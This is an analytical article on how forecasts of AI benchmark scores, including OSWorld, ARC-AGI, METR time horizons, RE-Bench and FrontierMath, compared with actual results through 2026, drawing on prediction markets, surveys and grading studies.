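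Grading errors at this rate could change a score by as much as AI 2027's forecast was off. CoACT-1 failed 39% of the tasks. If 14% of those failures were really successes, as in the sample, its true score would have been about 66%, just above the forecast. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and came from other agents. Dong and colleagues also looked only at failures, but some of OSWorld's checks are too lenient and pass agents that should fail. In one task, the user can't click on the right cell because the spreadsheet is zoomed in too far, and the script passes any agent that zooms out, even to an unreadable 10%. AI 2027 also forecast the score that the benchmark would report, which includes any grading errors.

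In July 2025, a commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* argued that changes to websites might limit OSWorld scores to around 70%. The best score passed that level within five months.

### Scores since the end of 2025

AI 2027 also predicted that the leading model would reach 80% on OSWorld in early 2026. If this date also refers to the end of the period, the deadline was the end of April. On 20 April 2026, a specialised model called Holo3 averaged 80.4% over two runs, so the forecast was narrowly right if a small specialised model can count as the leading one. If "early 2026" instead ended in February, the best official score was 74.5% and the forecast was more than five points too high. Either way, the scenario was closer on OSWorld than on SWE-bench Verified, where models reached the score it predicted for mid-2025 seven months late.

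As of 7 August 2026, the highest official score on OSWorld was 90.2%, from Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a harness that can run code. The best single model was Claude Fable 5, with 86.0%. Epoch AI estimated that about a tenth of the tasks were seriously faulty, so scores may have little room left to rise.

### Other computer-use benchmarks

OSWorld was the only computer-use benchmark in the AI 2025 survey and in AI 2027's mid-2025 forecasts, so high scores on two others can't show whether forecasters expected too much. In July 2026, Steel.dev, which collects leaderboards for AI agents, listed best scores of 74.3% on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, and 92.2% on BrowseComp, which tests finding information online. WebArena's scores may be somewhat too low, since 5 of the 23 failed runs that Dong and colleagues examined had given acceptable answers.

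OSWorld's much harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), came out too late for either set of forecasts. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long as the original tasks. In one, the agent files an expense claim through an old company portal. It has to find the right amounts among messy receipts, trace the orders through email and a bank account, and deal with a new message that arrives partway through.

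Scripts check an average of 27 points per task. Epoch AI reports the share of tasks on which an agent passes every check, while a partial score gives the average share of checks passed. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in full, the best result in the paper, and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Agents forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They rarely had trouble with the controls.

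Any forecast about this benchmark will depend on whether it uses the full-completion rate or the partial score. Steel.dev's July list had GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.6%, three times the best full-completion rate from June. That is probably a partial score, in which case GPT-5.6 Sol improved on Claude Opus 4.8 by about eight points.

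## Did scores on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles rise more slowly than expected?

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles, fell well short of one forecast in the ARC Prize competition but exceeded it on a separate leaderboard for commercial AI models. By September 2025, traders on Manifold expected the winner of that year's ARC Prize, which is for open-source programs, to score about 41%. The winning program scored 24%. The best score on the commercial leaderboard, which some forecasters confused with the competition, had reached 54% by the day the organisers announced the winner.

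### How the puzzles work

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of grids made of coloured squares, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and give the colour of every square in the result. One wrong square makes the answer wrong, but the solver gets two attempts.

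In an invented example, every starting grid has three hollow rectangles of different sizes and one loose coloured square. In every finished grid, the loose square is gone and its colour fills the largest rectangle. Most people would see the rule after two or three pairs. A program has to find the same rule and reject others that fit only some of the pairs, such as "fill the rectangle on the left". Language models receive the grids as tables of numbers, where each number stands for a colour.

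ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format, but its tasks are harder and often combine several rules. In the example above, the colour might fill the largest rectangle if the loose square touches the edge of the grid, and the smallest one otherwise. One aim was to remove tasks that programs could solve with methods that don't carry over to new problems. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* notes that the best entry in the first competition, in 2020, solved only 20% of the tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. The new version was much harder for AI models. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 at the same setting.

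The leaderboard lists a human score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2, but no individual got that score. According to the competition's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the final set contains only tasks that at least two of them solved. The average tester scored about 60%. These figures are compatible because if seven people each have an independent 60% chance of solving a task, there is a 98% chance that at least two will solve it.

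The blog post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that the fair figure for an individual is even lower, around 53%. It also notes that the 98% listed for ARC-AGI-1 came from one person who tried all 100 private tasks. Comparing that 98% with the 100% for ARC-AGI-2 makes the newer version look slightly easier for people, though its makers designed it to be harder for them too.

### A capped competition and an open leaderboard

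ARC Prize (2025), the non-profit behind the benchmark, ran the 2025 competition from 26 March to 3 November on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. It offered a Grand Prize of $700,000 for scoring at least 85% on a hidden set of tasks. The programs had no internet access, so they couldn't use models such as GPT or Claude, and teams had to publish their code before they saw their final scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which also covers the earlier versions, gives the computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task.

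ARC Prize tests commercial models on a different hidden set and publishes the results on its open leaderboard. These models can use the internet and much more computing power, as long as the whole run costs less than $10,000.

ARC Prize published results from both contests on 5 December 2025. The competition's winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03% at $0.20 per task. The best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task. A harness by the start-up Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, but it cost about $30 per task, roughly 70 times what the competition allowed.

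### Forecasts for the 2025 winner

In Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025* market, traders bet on which of ten ranges the top score would fall in. A snapshot taken no later than 13 September 2025, at least seven weeks before the competition ended, showed an expected score of 41.5%. Traders thought 30–40% was the most likely range and gave it a 33% chance. They gave a 23% chance to 20–30%, the range that turned out to be correct.

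The expected score somewhat overstates the error, because it is an average and small chances of very high scores pull it up. The same prices imply a median of about 37%, which was still 13 points too high. That error is larger than the error in any of the four forecasts for SWE-bench Verified.

However, only 29 people had traded, using play money, and their prices were inconsistent. The prices for the ranges from 50% upwards implied about a 25% chance that the winner would score at least 50%, but a separate market on that question stood at 16%. Anyone who noticed could have profited by betting on both markets. The high ranges may therefore have been overpriced because few people were paying attention, rather than because many people expected such high scores.

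Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* is weaker evidence of overestimation. Traders put the probability at 30% in spring 2025, 16% by mid-September and 6% by the end of October. The market resolved to "no" on 5 December. A single "no" does little to show that 30% was too high, and the traders' estimates moved in the right direction as the deadline approached.

Forecasters on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, did better. The question *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) closed with a 54% chance on the correct range of 20–30% and 28% on 30–45%. That implies a median of about 26.5%, less than three points too high. But only 17 people took part, and they could revise their answers until the day after entries closed. By then they had seen months of live standings on Kaggle, so they had an easier job than Manifold's traders in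 September.

A larger group had also expected modest scores earlier in the year. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) covered the top score on Kaggle's live leaderboard on 31 August. When the question closed on 1 August, the median forecast from 124 forecasters was 24%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 22% to 26.7%.

That median was probably close to the August score, though the exact error is uncertain. The forecasters could see the standings until a month before the date, and a top score normally can't fall. The top score probably hadn't risen far above their range either, since a table by the technology firm IntuitionLabs lists NVARC's Kaggle score as 27.64%. NVARC's official score is lower, at 24.03%, because the final ranking used different hidden tasks from the live standings.

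If the Metaculus forecasters were about right, Manifold's traders expected a jump of more than ten points in the last weeks of the competition. Some may have been thinking of the wrong contest. In the comments on the 50% market, traders had to work out that only open-source entries within the computing limit would count. Later, when someone brought up GPT-5, another trader asked what commercial models had to do with it.

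Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* gives clearer evidence of this confusion. Forecasters gave most of the probability to OpenAI, Google and other large AI companies, whose commercial models couldn't enter. The correct answer, "another organization", got 28%. But confusion can't explain every high forecast, because some traders on Manifold understood the rules well. One of them offered large even-odds bets against a score of 50%.

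Forecasters had already made a wrong prediction a year earlier because of eligibility rules. For the 2024 prize, which used ARC-AGI-1, the 45 forecasters on Good Judgment Open gave a 94% chance to a winning score of 55–70% and only 2% to the correct range, 40–55%. The top entry scored 55.5%, within the range they favored, but its team chose not to publish the code, so the prize went to an entry that had scored 53.5%.

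### The market on the first version's prize

In December 2024, traders were much more hopeful about the Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-1. They put the chance at 49% in a 16 December copy of Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* To win, an entry had to score at least 85% on the private tasks under the prize rules.

Some traders pointed to a recent paper on test-time training, a method that adjusts a model's internal settings while it works on a task. The paper reported 53% on the public tasks, and 61.9% when the method was combined with others. One optimistic trader said the forecast was mostly "vibes based". The trader thought the tasks looked easy, companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and beating the benchmark would bring prestige.

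Four days after that copy, OpenAI announced o3. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), reported that o3 had scored 75.7% within the leaderboard's $10,000 limit. A version using 172 times as much computing power scored 87.5%. This passed the 85% mark, but o3 couldn't win the prize because it was a closed commercial system.

Nobody won the prize in 2025. ARC Prize had replaced the ARC-AGI-1 tasks with ARC-AGI-2 in March, so teams could no longer win it on the old tasks. The market's creator had promised to keep the 85% requirement if the organisers changed theirs, but that made no difference once the competition switched puzzles. The market's 49% forecast was too high in hindsight, though it was close to even odds and the organisers' decision strongly affected the outcome.

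During 2025, the chance of someone winning the ARC-AGI-1 prize by the end of the year fell to about 10% on Manifold. But traders in another Manifold market, *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set*, gave a 91% chance of reaching 85% by the start of 2026. That market allowed commercial models and used the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

### Commercial models on ARC-AGI-2

Scores on the open leaderboard rose from about 3% to 84.6% in ten months. The figures below come from ARC Prize and IntuitionLabs.

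| Date | System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8.6% |
| 5 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| 5 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | 54% |
| Later in December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |

Manifold's expected score of 41.5% would therefore have been an underestimate if the question had been about these systems.

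Progress was slow at first. By June 2025 the record had risen by fewer than six points, which disappointed people who expected a sudden jump. One trader on the 50% market recalled that a related market had gone above 50% in anticipation of GPT-5, and wrote that they lost their bet when GPT-5 "underperformed". This one trader's recollection is the closest thing to a documented overestimate for commercial models in 2025. The AI 2025 survey had no question about ARC-AGI-2 because it closed before the benchmark existed. In the spring, Manifold's traders gave a 5% chance that any model would score 70% within three months of the benchmark's release, and they were right to doubt it. The other possible overestimate is Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, an early 2026 market with an April deadline.

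Before the end of 2025, an AI system outscored the average human tester on the public tasks, which aren't used for official scores. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq's harness scored 75% on these tasks with GPT-5.2, for less than $8 per task.

The rise may overstate how much better the models became at unfamiliar puzzles. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning correctly used the benchmark's colour code, matching 3 with green and 6 with magenta. The test instructions never mentioned ARC or its colours, so ARC Prize concluded that the model had probably seen a lot of ARC data in training. The hidden tasks resemble the public ones, so such training could raise scores even if no hidden task had leaked. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much the training had helped, or whether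 the companies had done it deliberately.

By October 2026, the best scores were probably above 90%. The 755 forecasters on Metaculus had a median forecast of 96.5% for the highest score before 2027, with a lower quartile of 94.4%. A record can only rise, so such a narrow range suggests that the record was already close to it.

### Forecasts for 2026 were too low

The prize forecasts went wrong in the opposite direction a year later. In autumn 2025, traders on Manifold gave a 32% chance that someone would win the Grand Prize by the end of 2026. After the 2025 results, one trader bet against it when the market gave it a 40% chance, and called the gap to the required score of 85% "enormous". The best open-source program that met the computing limit had scored 24%, and even commercial models without that limit had reached only about 77% by this trader's count.

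Four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from NVARC's 24.03% a year earlier. Chen received the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Even a model with 76 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny for a current AI model, scored 35.69% on the public standings. That score was close to the median that Manifold's traders had implied for the 2025 winner.

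Forecasters also underestimated progress on ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) launched on 25 March 2026. It replaces the grids with simple turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. Players have to explore each game, work out how to win, and use what they learn on harder levels. The score compares the number of actions an AI system needs on each level with a human baseline, and a system that completes every level in no more actions than the baseline scores 100%. The best commercial model scored less than 1% at launch.

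Traders on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* gave a 52% chance that a model would reach 50% before January 2027, so their median was around the end of 2026. Progress looked slow until the summer. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the best verified score in July at 7.78%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, almost four months before the traders' median date.

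That was its score in ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 99.9% in a second harness that also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The organisers had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after learning to win. In the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

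The organisers had also made the scoring more generous in April. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline was the second-best human player, whose result on some levels depended on a lucky early choice. The new baseline is the median among players who completed the level. The change can account for only a small part of the rise, because the best score was still below 8% three months later.

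With about seven months of the year left, traders on Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* put the chance that a model would match the human baseline at 16%. One trader put it below 1%. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%, but only in the harness that keeps its reasoning. The best score in the standard harness is 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2, so whether the traders were wrong depends on which harness counts.

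## Which forecasts about long agentic tasks were too high?

The clearest overestimate for long tasks came from an erroneous graph that the AI Futures Project shared alongside the AI 2027 scenario. The graph projected growth in the time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete. Actual growth was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as the forecasting model behind it predicted. On RE-Bench, two of the scenario's authors forecast too high a score, while the AI 2025 survey's median was almost exactly right. By early 2026, forecasts of the time horizon were mostly too low.

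### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because single benchmarks saturate too quickly to compare models released years apart. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data to a new format, with the rules worked out from examples, takes about an hour. The seven RE-Bench problems count as eight hours each.

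The researchers first timed professionals with about five years' experience on average as they worked on the tasks, recording more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. On RE-Bench, success meant matching the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve that can be written as:

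p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The values of h and β are those that best match the model's results. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/β).

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. That implies a β of about 0.8, and the same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task. These chances are averages over tasks that differ a lot. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

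From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204. These growth rates are more reliable than any single horizon, because a mistake in the estimates of how long tasks take humans shifts all the models' horizons together. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in those estimates. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

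### The error in the AI 2027 graph

The curve on the AI 2027 graph was superexponential, meaning that each doubling took less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling took six months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the second would take 5.4 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. Forecasters strongly disagree about how much of this kind of growth to expect, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that different assumptions about it can lead to vastly different predictions.

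After tdo (2025) posted GPT-5's results in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter compared them with the graph's superexponential line. The commenter read the line as showing an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's 25 minutes, and called the result strong evidence against the forecasting model.

By METR's measurements, the published line was at least 2.7 times too high for the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest measured 80% horizon was still only 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, which was still below the line's value for the end of 2025, so the forecast was already more than four months late.

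But the line on the graph didn't show what the model had predicted. When the AI Futures Project graded its forecasts in early 2026, it compared measured progress on the 80% horizon with both the line and a central trajectory from the April 2025 model. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the line implied and 1.04 times as fast as the trajectory. That difference comes entirely from the forecasters' mistake in the graph. Anyone who relied on the graph overestimated progress, but the commenter's argument against the model fails.

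In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated that progress was faster in 2025 than before, with a doubling time of about 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. The post also recalled reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than a quarter of that. The eight-hour figure was an illustration of very fast progress, so falling short of it is weaker evidence of overestimation than missing a median forecast would be.

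The figure of 1.04 only partly supports the AI 2027 model. The AI Futures Project took the central trajectory from model runs in which a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers, arrives in March 2027. Keeping pace with that fast scenario isn't the same as matching the group's median forecast. The group also says that its newer model, had it existed in April 2025, would have given a pace between 0.66 and 1.04. A better model might therefore have produced a forecast that was somewhat too high.

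A superexponential curve is also hard to test early, because most of its rise comes late. The central trajectory puts the 80% horizon at about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Reaching 120 hours from 1.5 hours or less at the end of 2025 would take more than six doublings in a year, or about one every two months.

Growth in 2026 has been fast, but the trajectory that was on pace for 2025 will probably prove too high for 2026. METR published its latest measurements in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If a work week is the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure, the 80% horizon is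 much shorter. Even if a work week is the 80% horizon, it is only a third of the trajectory's value for the end of December.

The AI Futures Project's newer model has a version of the AI 2027 scenario with even steeper progress, reaching an 80% horizon of about a year by the end of 2026. Although actual progress is behind the scenario on some measures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's own contribution to the speed of AI research is five months ahead of it.

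Forecasters might have expected too much from the 80% horizon because of how difficulty varies with length in METR's tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI models, 30-minute tasks were barely harder than two-minute tasks. A small improvement could therefore raise a model's horizon from two minutes to 30, after which each doubling would need a larger improvement.

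The 80% horizon rose from 25 minutes for GPT-5 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview in about nine months, doubling roughly every three months. Progress did not slow, although a slowdown would have been reasonable to expect because GPT-5's horizon was near the top of the easy range.

### RE-Bench

RE-Bench is part of METR's task set, but forecasters also predicted scores on it separately. Its problems include speeding up code that runs on a graphics chip and fine-tuning GPT-2, an early language model. Each problem is scored on progress and has no pass mark.

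The best score was about 0.6 when the AI 2025 survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 1.1, slightly above the reference solution's score of 1. Binksmith and colleagues called the forecasters bullish for expecting AI to close most of the gap to the best human performance within a year. By May, OpenAI's o4-mini had beaten the median human expert on five of the problems when the model and the experts each had 32 hours in total. The final score was 1.13, for a gain ratio (actual gain divided by forecast gain) of 1.06. If anything, the median forecast was too low, since the final evaluation was incomplete.

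Smaller groups of forecasters missed in both directions. In a thinly traded version of the Manifold market, the most likely range for the score was 1.2 to 1.4, at 28%. The prices imply a median of about 1.26, which was 0.13 too high. On Metaculus, the estimate from 16 forecasters was 0.93, which was 0.20 too low.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, overestimated progress on RE-Bench. According to the AI Futures Project, RE-Bench was the question on which each did worst relative to other forecasters. Overall, Larsen ranked 16th and Kokotajlo 41st out of 413. Kokotajlo answered before OpenAI announced o3 and Larsen answered afterwards, so excitement about o3 can't explain both errors.

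According to Epoch AI, respondents who forecast 1.2 or more expected companies to train heavily for this kind of problem. They also thought reasoning models would suit it because a system gets quick feedback on whether a change has helped. Respondents had made similar arguments about SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was too high. The median for this benchmark was nearly exact, so these arguments alone can't explain why forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score.

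A few respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the average estimated maximum across its problems. The estimated maximums for individual problems range from 1.25 to 2.53. Epoch AI's analyst suspected that these respondents hadn't considered the limit.

### Low scores without a forecast

TheAgentCompany tests agents on office work at a simulated software company. In spring 2025, Manifold listed the market *What will AI score on TheAgentCompany benchmark in early 2026?* with the label "42% chance". That label doesn't fit a question that asks for a score, but Manifold allows markets to resolve to a percentage. If this one worked that way, traders expected a score of about 42%. The listing doesn't include the rules or an outcome, so it isn't evidence of an overestimate.

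A low score counts as a forecasting miss only if someone had forecast a higher one for that date under the same rules. This applies to results on the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents freelance projects to complete, and Vending-Bench, which has them run a simulated vending-machine business. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work and found that none met Epoch's standard for employees, but this finding doesn't contradict any forecast of a benchmark score.

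Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon forecasts were far too high. The essay compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does research tasks inside those companies. An extrapolation of METR's chart gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's data, which would be about 12 minutes.

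The comparison is a serious objection to using METR's chart to predict when AI will automate research. It doesn't show that forecasts of METR's own measurements were too high, because the companies' tasks are different and much messier. Kwa and colleagues had already found that models do worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. A task's measured length also depends heavily on whose time is used. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

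### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Forecasters gave very different time horizons for the end of 2026, even when they were predicting the same quantity.

| Forecast | Date made | Success rate | Time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 model, central trajectory | April 2025 | 80% | About 120 hours |
| Ajeya Cotra, median | January 2026 | 50% | 24 hours |
| Ajeya Cotra, revised guess | March 2026 | 50% | Over 100 hours |
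| Expert panel, median | April–May 2026 | 80% | 3.4 hours |

Cotra's January median of 24 hours was already slightly above the trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon at the time, about five hours, and growth at the 2019–2025 rate would have brought the record to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she went higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a one-in-five chance to anything above 40 hours.

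Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours. Because the 95% range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, Cotra gave more weight to the longest tasks. METR had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In an early March post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra replaced her forecast with a guess that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

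Cotra's January forecast looks too low. A work week is about 40 hours, so if Faisal's figure is a 50% horizon, the record had passed her median of 24 hours by November and roughly matched the top of her range. Her revised guess is harder to judge, but it may be slightly too high. GPT-6 Astra was out by early September, and if the horizon was 40 hours then and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 85 hours at the end of December.

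The AI Futures Project also came to expect faster progress that spring. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. A doubling time of 5.5 months multiplies the horizon by about 4.5 in a year, while one of 4 months multiplies it by 8. The group wrote that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months.

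The expert panel was too cautious even though its members answered later. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. The median forecasts for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours for the experts, 3.5 for the superforecasters and 3 for the public. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts'.

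The panel also forecast when a model would first reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The experts' median was 2030, the superforecasters' 2028 and the public's 2037. In the models Kwa and colleagues studied, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of roughly 7 to 10 hours, so a model may already have reached eight hours in 2026.

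METR's tasks were becoming too easy to settle such forecasts precisely. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one error in its statistical model had lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. By May, it was warning that its existing tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. The November update added longer tasks, without which a forecast of 100 hours could not be resolved.

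## Did forecasters read too much into o3's sudden gains?

Forecasters read somewhat too much into o3's result on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark where it made its most dramatic gain. In the AI 2025 survey, forecasts made after OpenAI announced the model were about 10 points too high. But earlier forecasts were about 30 points too low, so the news brought forecasts closer to the actual score. Epoch AI has since corrected many faulty problems in FrontierMath, and even the later forecasts look too low compared with scores on the corrected version.

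### The announcement

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, three weeks after the survey opened, and reported that it scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The previous best score was 2%, shared by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FrontierMath has several hundred problems that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each problem has an answer, such as a number or a matrix, that a program can check, and the benchmark's makers aimed to keep the chance of a lucky guess below 1%.

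Binksmith and colleagues, who organised the survey, gave later respondents an estimated score of 24% for o3, marked as unconfirmed. The survey's rules capped computing costs, and nobody outside OpenAI knew exactly what o3's result had cost, so they estimated what it would have scored at a human-like cost.

The model also set records on SWE-bench Verified and the first version of ARC-AGI, but it solved almost none of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. At its high setting, it gave no answer or ran out of time on most of them, according to the April 2025 forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

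### Forecasts before and after o3

According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard made their forecasts before the announcement, and the other 275 made theirs after it. Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median forecast for FrontierMath was "around 30%" below the result of 40.7%, and the later group's was about 10% above it. These must be percentage points, so the medians were roughly 11% and 51%. A relative difference of 30% would put the earlier median at about 28%, but Binksmith and colleagues say that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded that median.

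The survey's overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but mainly because it fell between these two groups. It doesn't show that the typical respondent foresaw the result.

For the other benchmarks, AI Digest charted the two groups separately and described the later forecasts as generally more bullish. The medians below combine both groups.

| Benchmark | Best score before o3 | Score reported for o3 | Survey median | Result |
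|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | None | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Cybench | 35% | None | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | None | 60% | 72.6% |

The survey median was too high only on SWE-bench Verified, where o3 had a striking new score. The later FrontierMath median was also too high. On the three benchmarks without an o3 score, the medians were about right or too low. We would expect this pattern if forecasters had overreacted to o3's published results, but five benchmarks are too few to show that they did.

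Ajeya Cotra's forecasts are evidence against o3 as the main cause of the overestimates. She registered them on 13 December, a week before the o3 announcement, and most were still too high. The exception she names on Planned Obsolescence is FrontierMath, where o3 made the biggest difference and her forecast was too low.

### How much of the change was due to o3

The two medians come from different groups of people, so the 40-point gap between them doesn't measure how far anyone changed their mind. If the second group had a larger share of people who expected human-level AI soon, that would also have raised its median, because those people tended to forecast higher scores.

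Most of the gap probably comes from o3. A record score can't go down, so anyone who accepted o3's score had to forecast at least 24%. This minimum accounts for 13 of the gap's 40 points, apart from any change in expectations about future progress.

The new starting score, OpenAI's 24%, may have been too high. o3's best result in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%, and the survey's final result also came from Epoch AI's tests. The later group's median forecast was about 27 points above 24%. The same rise from 18.7% would have given a forecast of about 45%, halving the error. An equal rise in log-odds would have given about 43%, two points too high. At least half of the apparent overreaction could therefore come from comparing OpenAI's measurement at the start with Epoch AI's at the end.

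The delay was also short. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch AI had withheld, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Its overall score was about 50%, which roughly matched the later group's median two to three months after the date they were asked about. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but the difference between the model's scores on the two sets was not statistically significant.

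### Why Anson Ho expected more than 50%

Anson Ho, the Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey results, made a similar error in May 2025. He expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

The higher figure was based on the benchmark's three levels of difficulty. About 25% of the problems were at undergraduate level, 50% at graduate level and 25% at research level, so models that learned to solve most of the undergraduate and graduate problems would score close to 75%. Ho also cites simulations of benchmark progress, based on the little data available, as a reason to expect a high score.

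He later identified two mistakes. First, he had treated the levels as a good guide to what AI systems can solve. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a research-level problem from an informal argument without doing the intended work, and it can fail on a problem that mathematicians consider easier. Second, he had changed his views too much after o3. Only the second mistake was an overreaction, and the argument for 75% doesn't depend on it.

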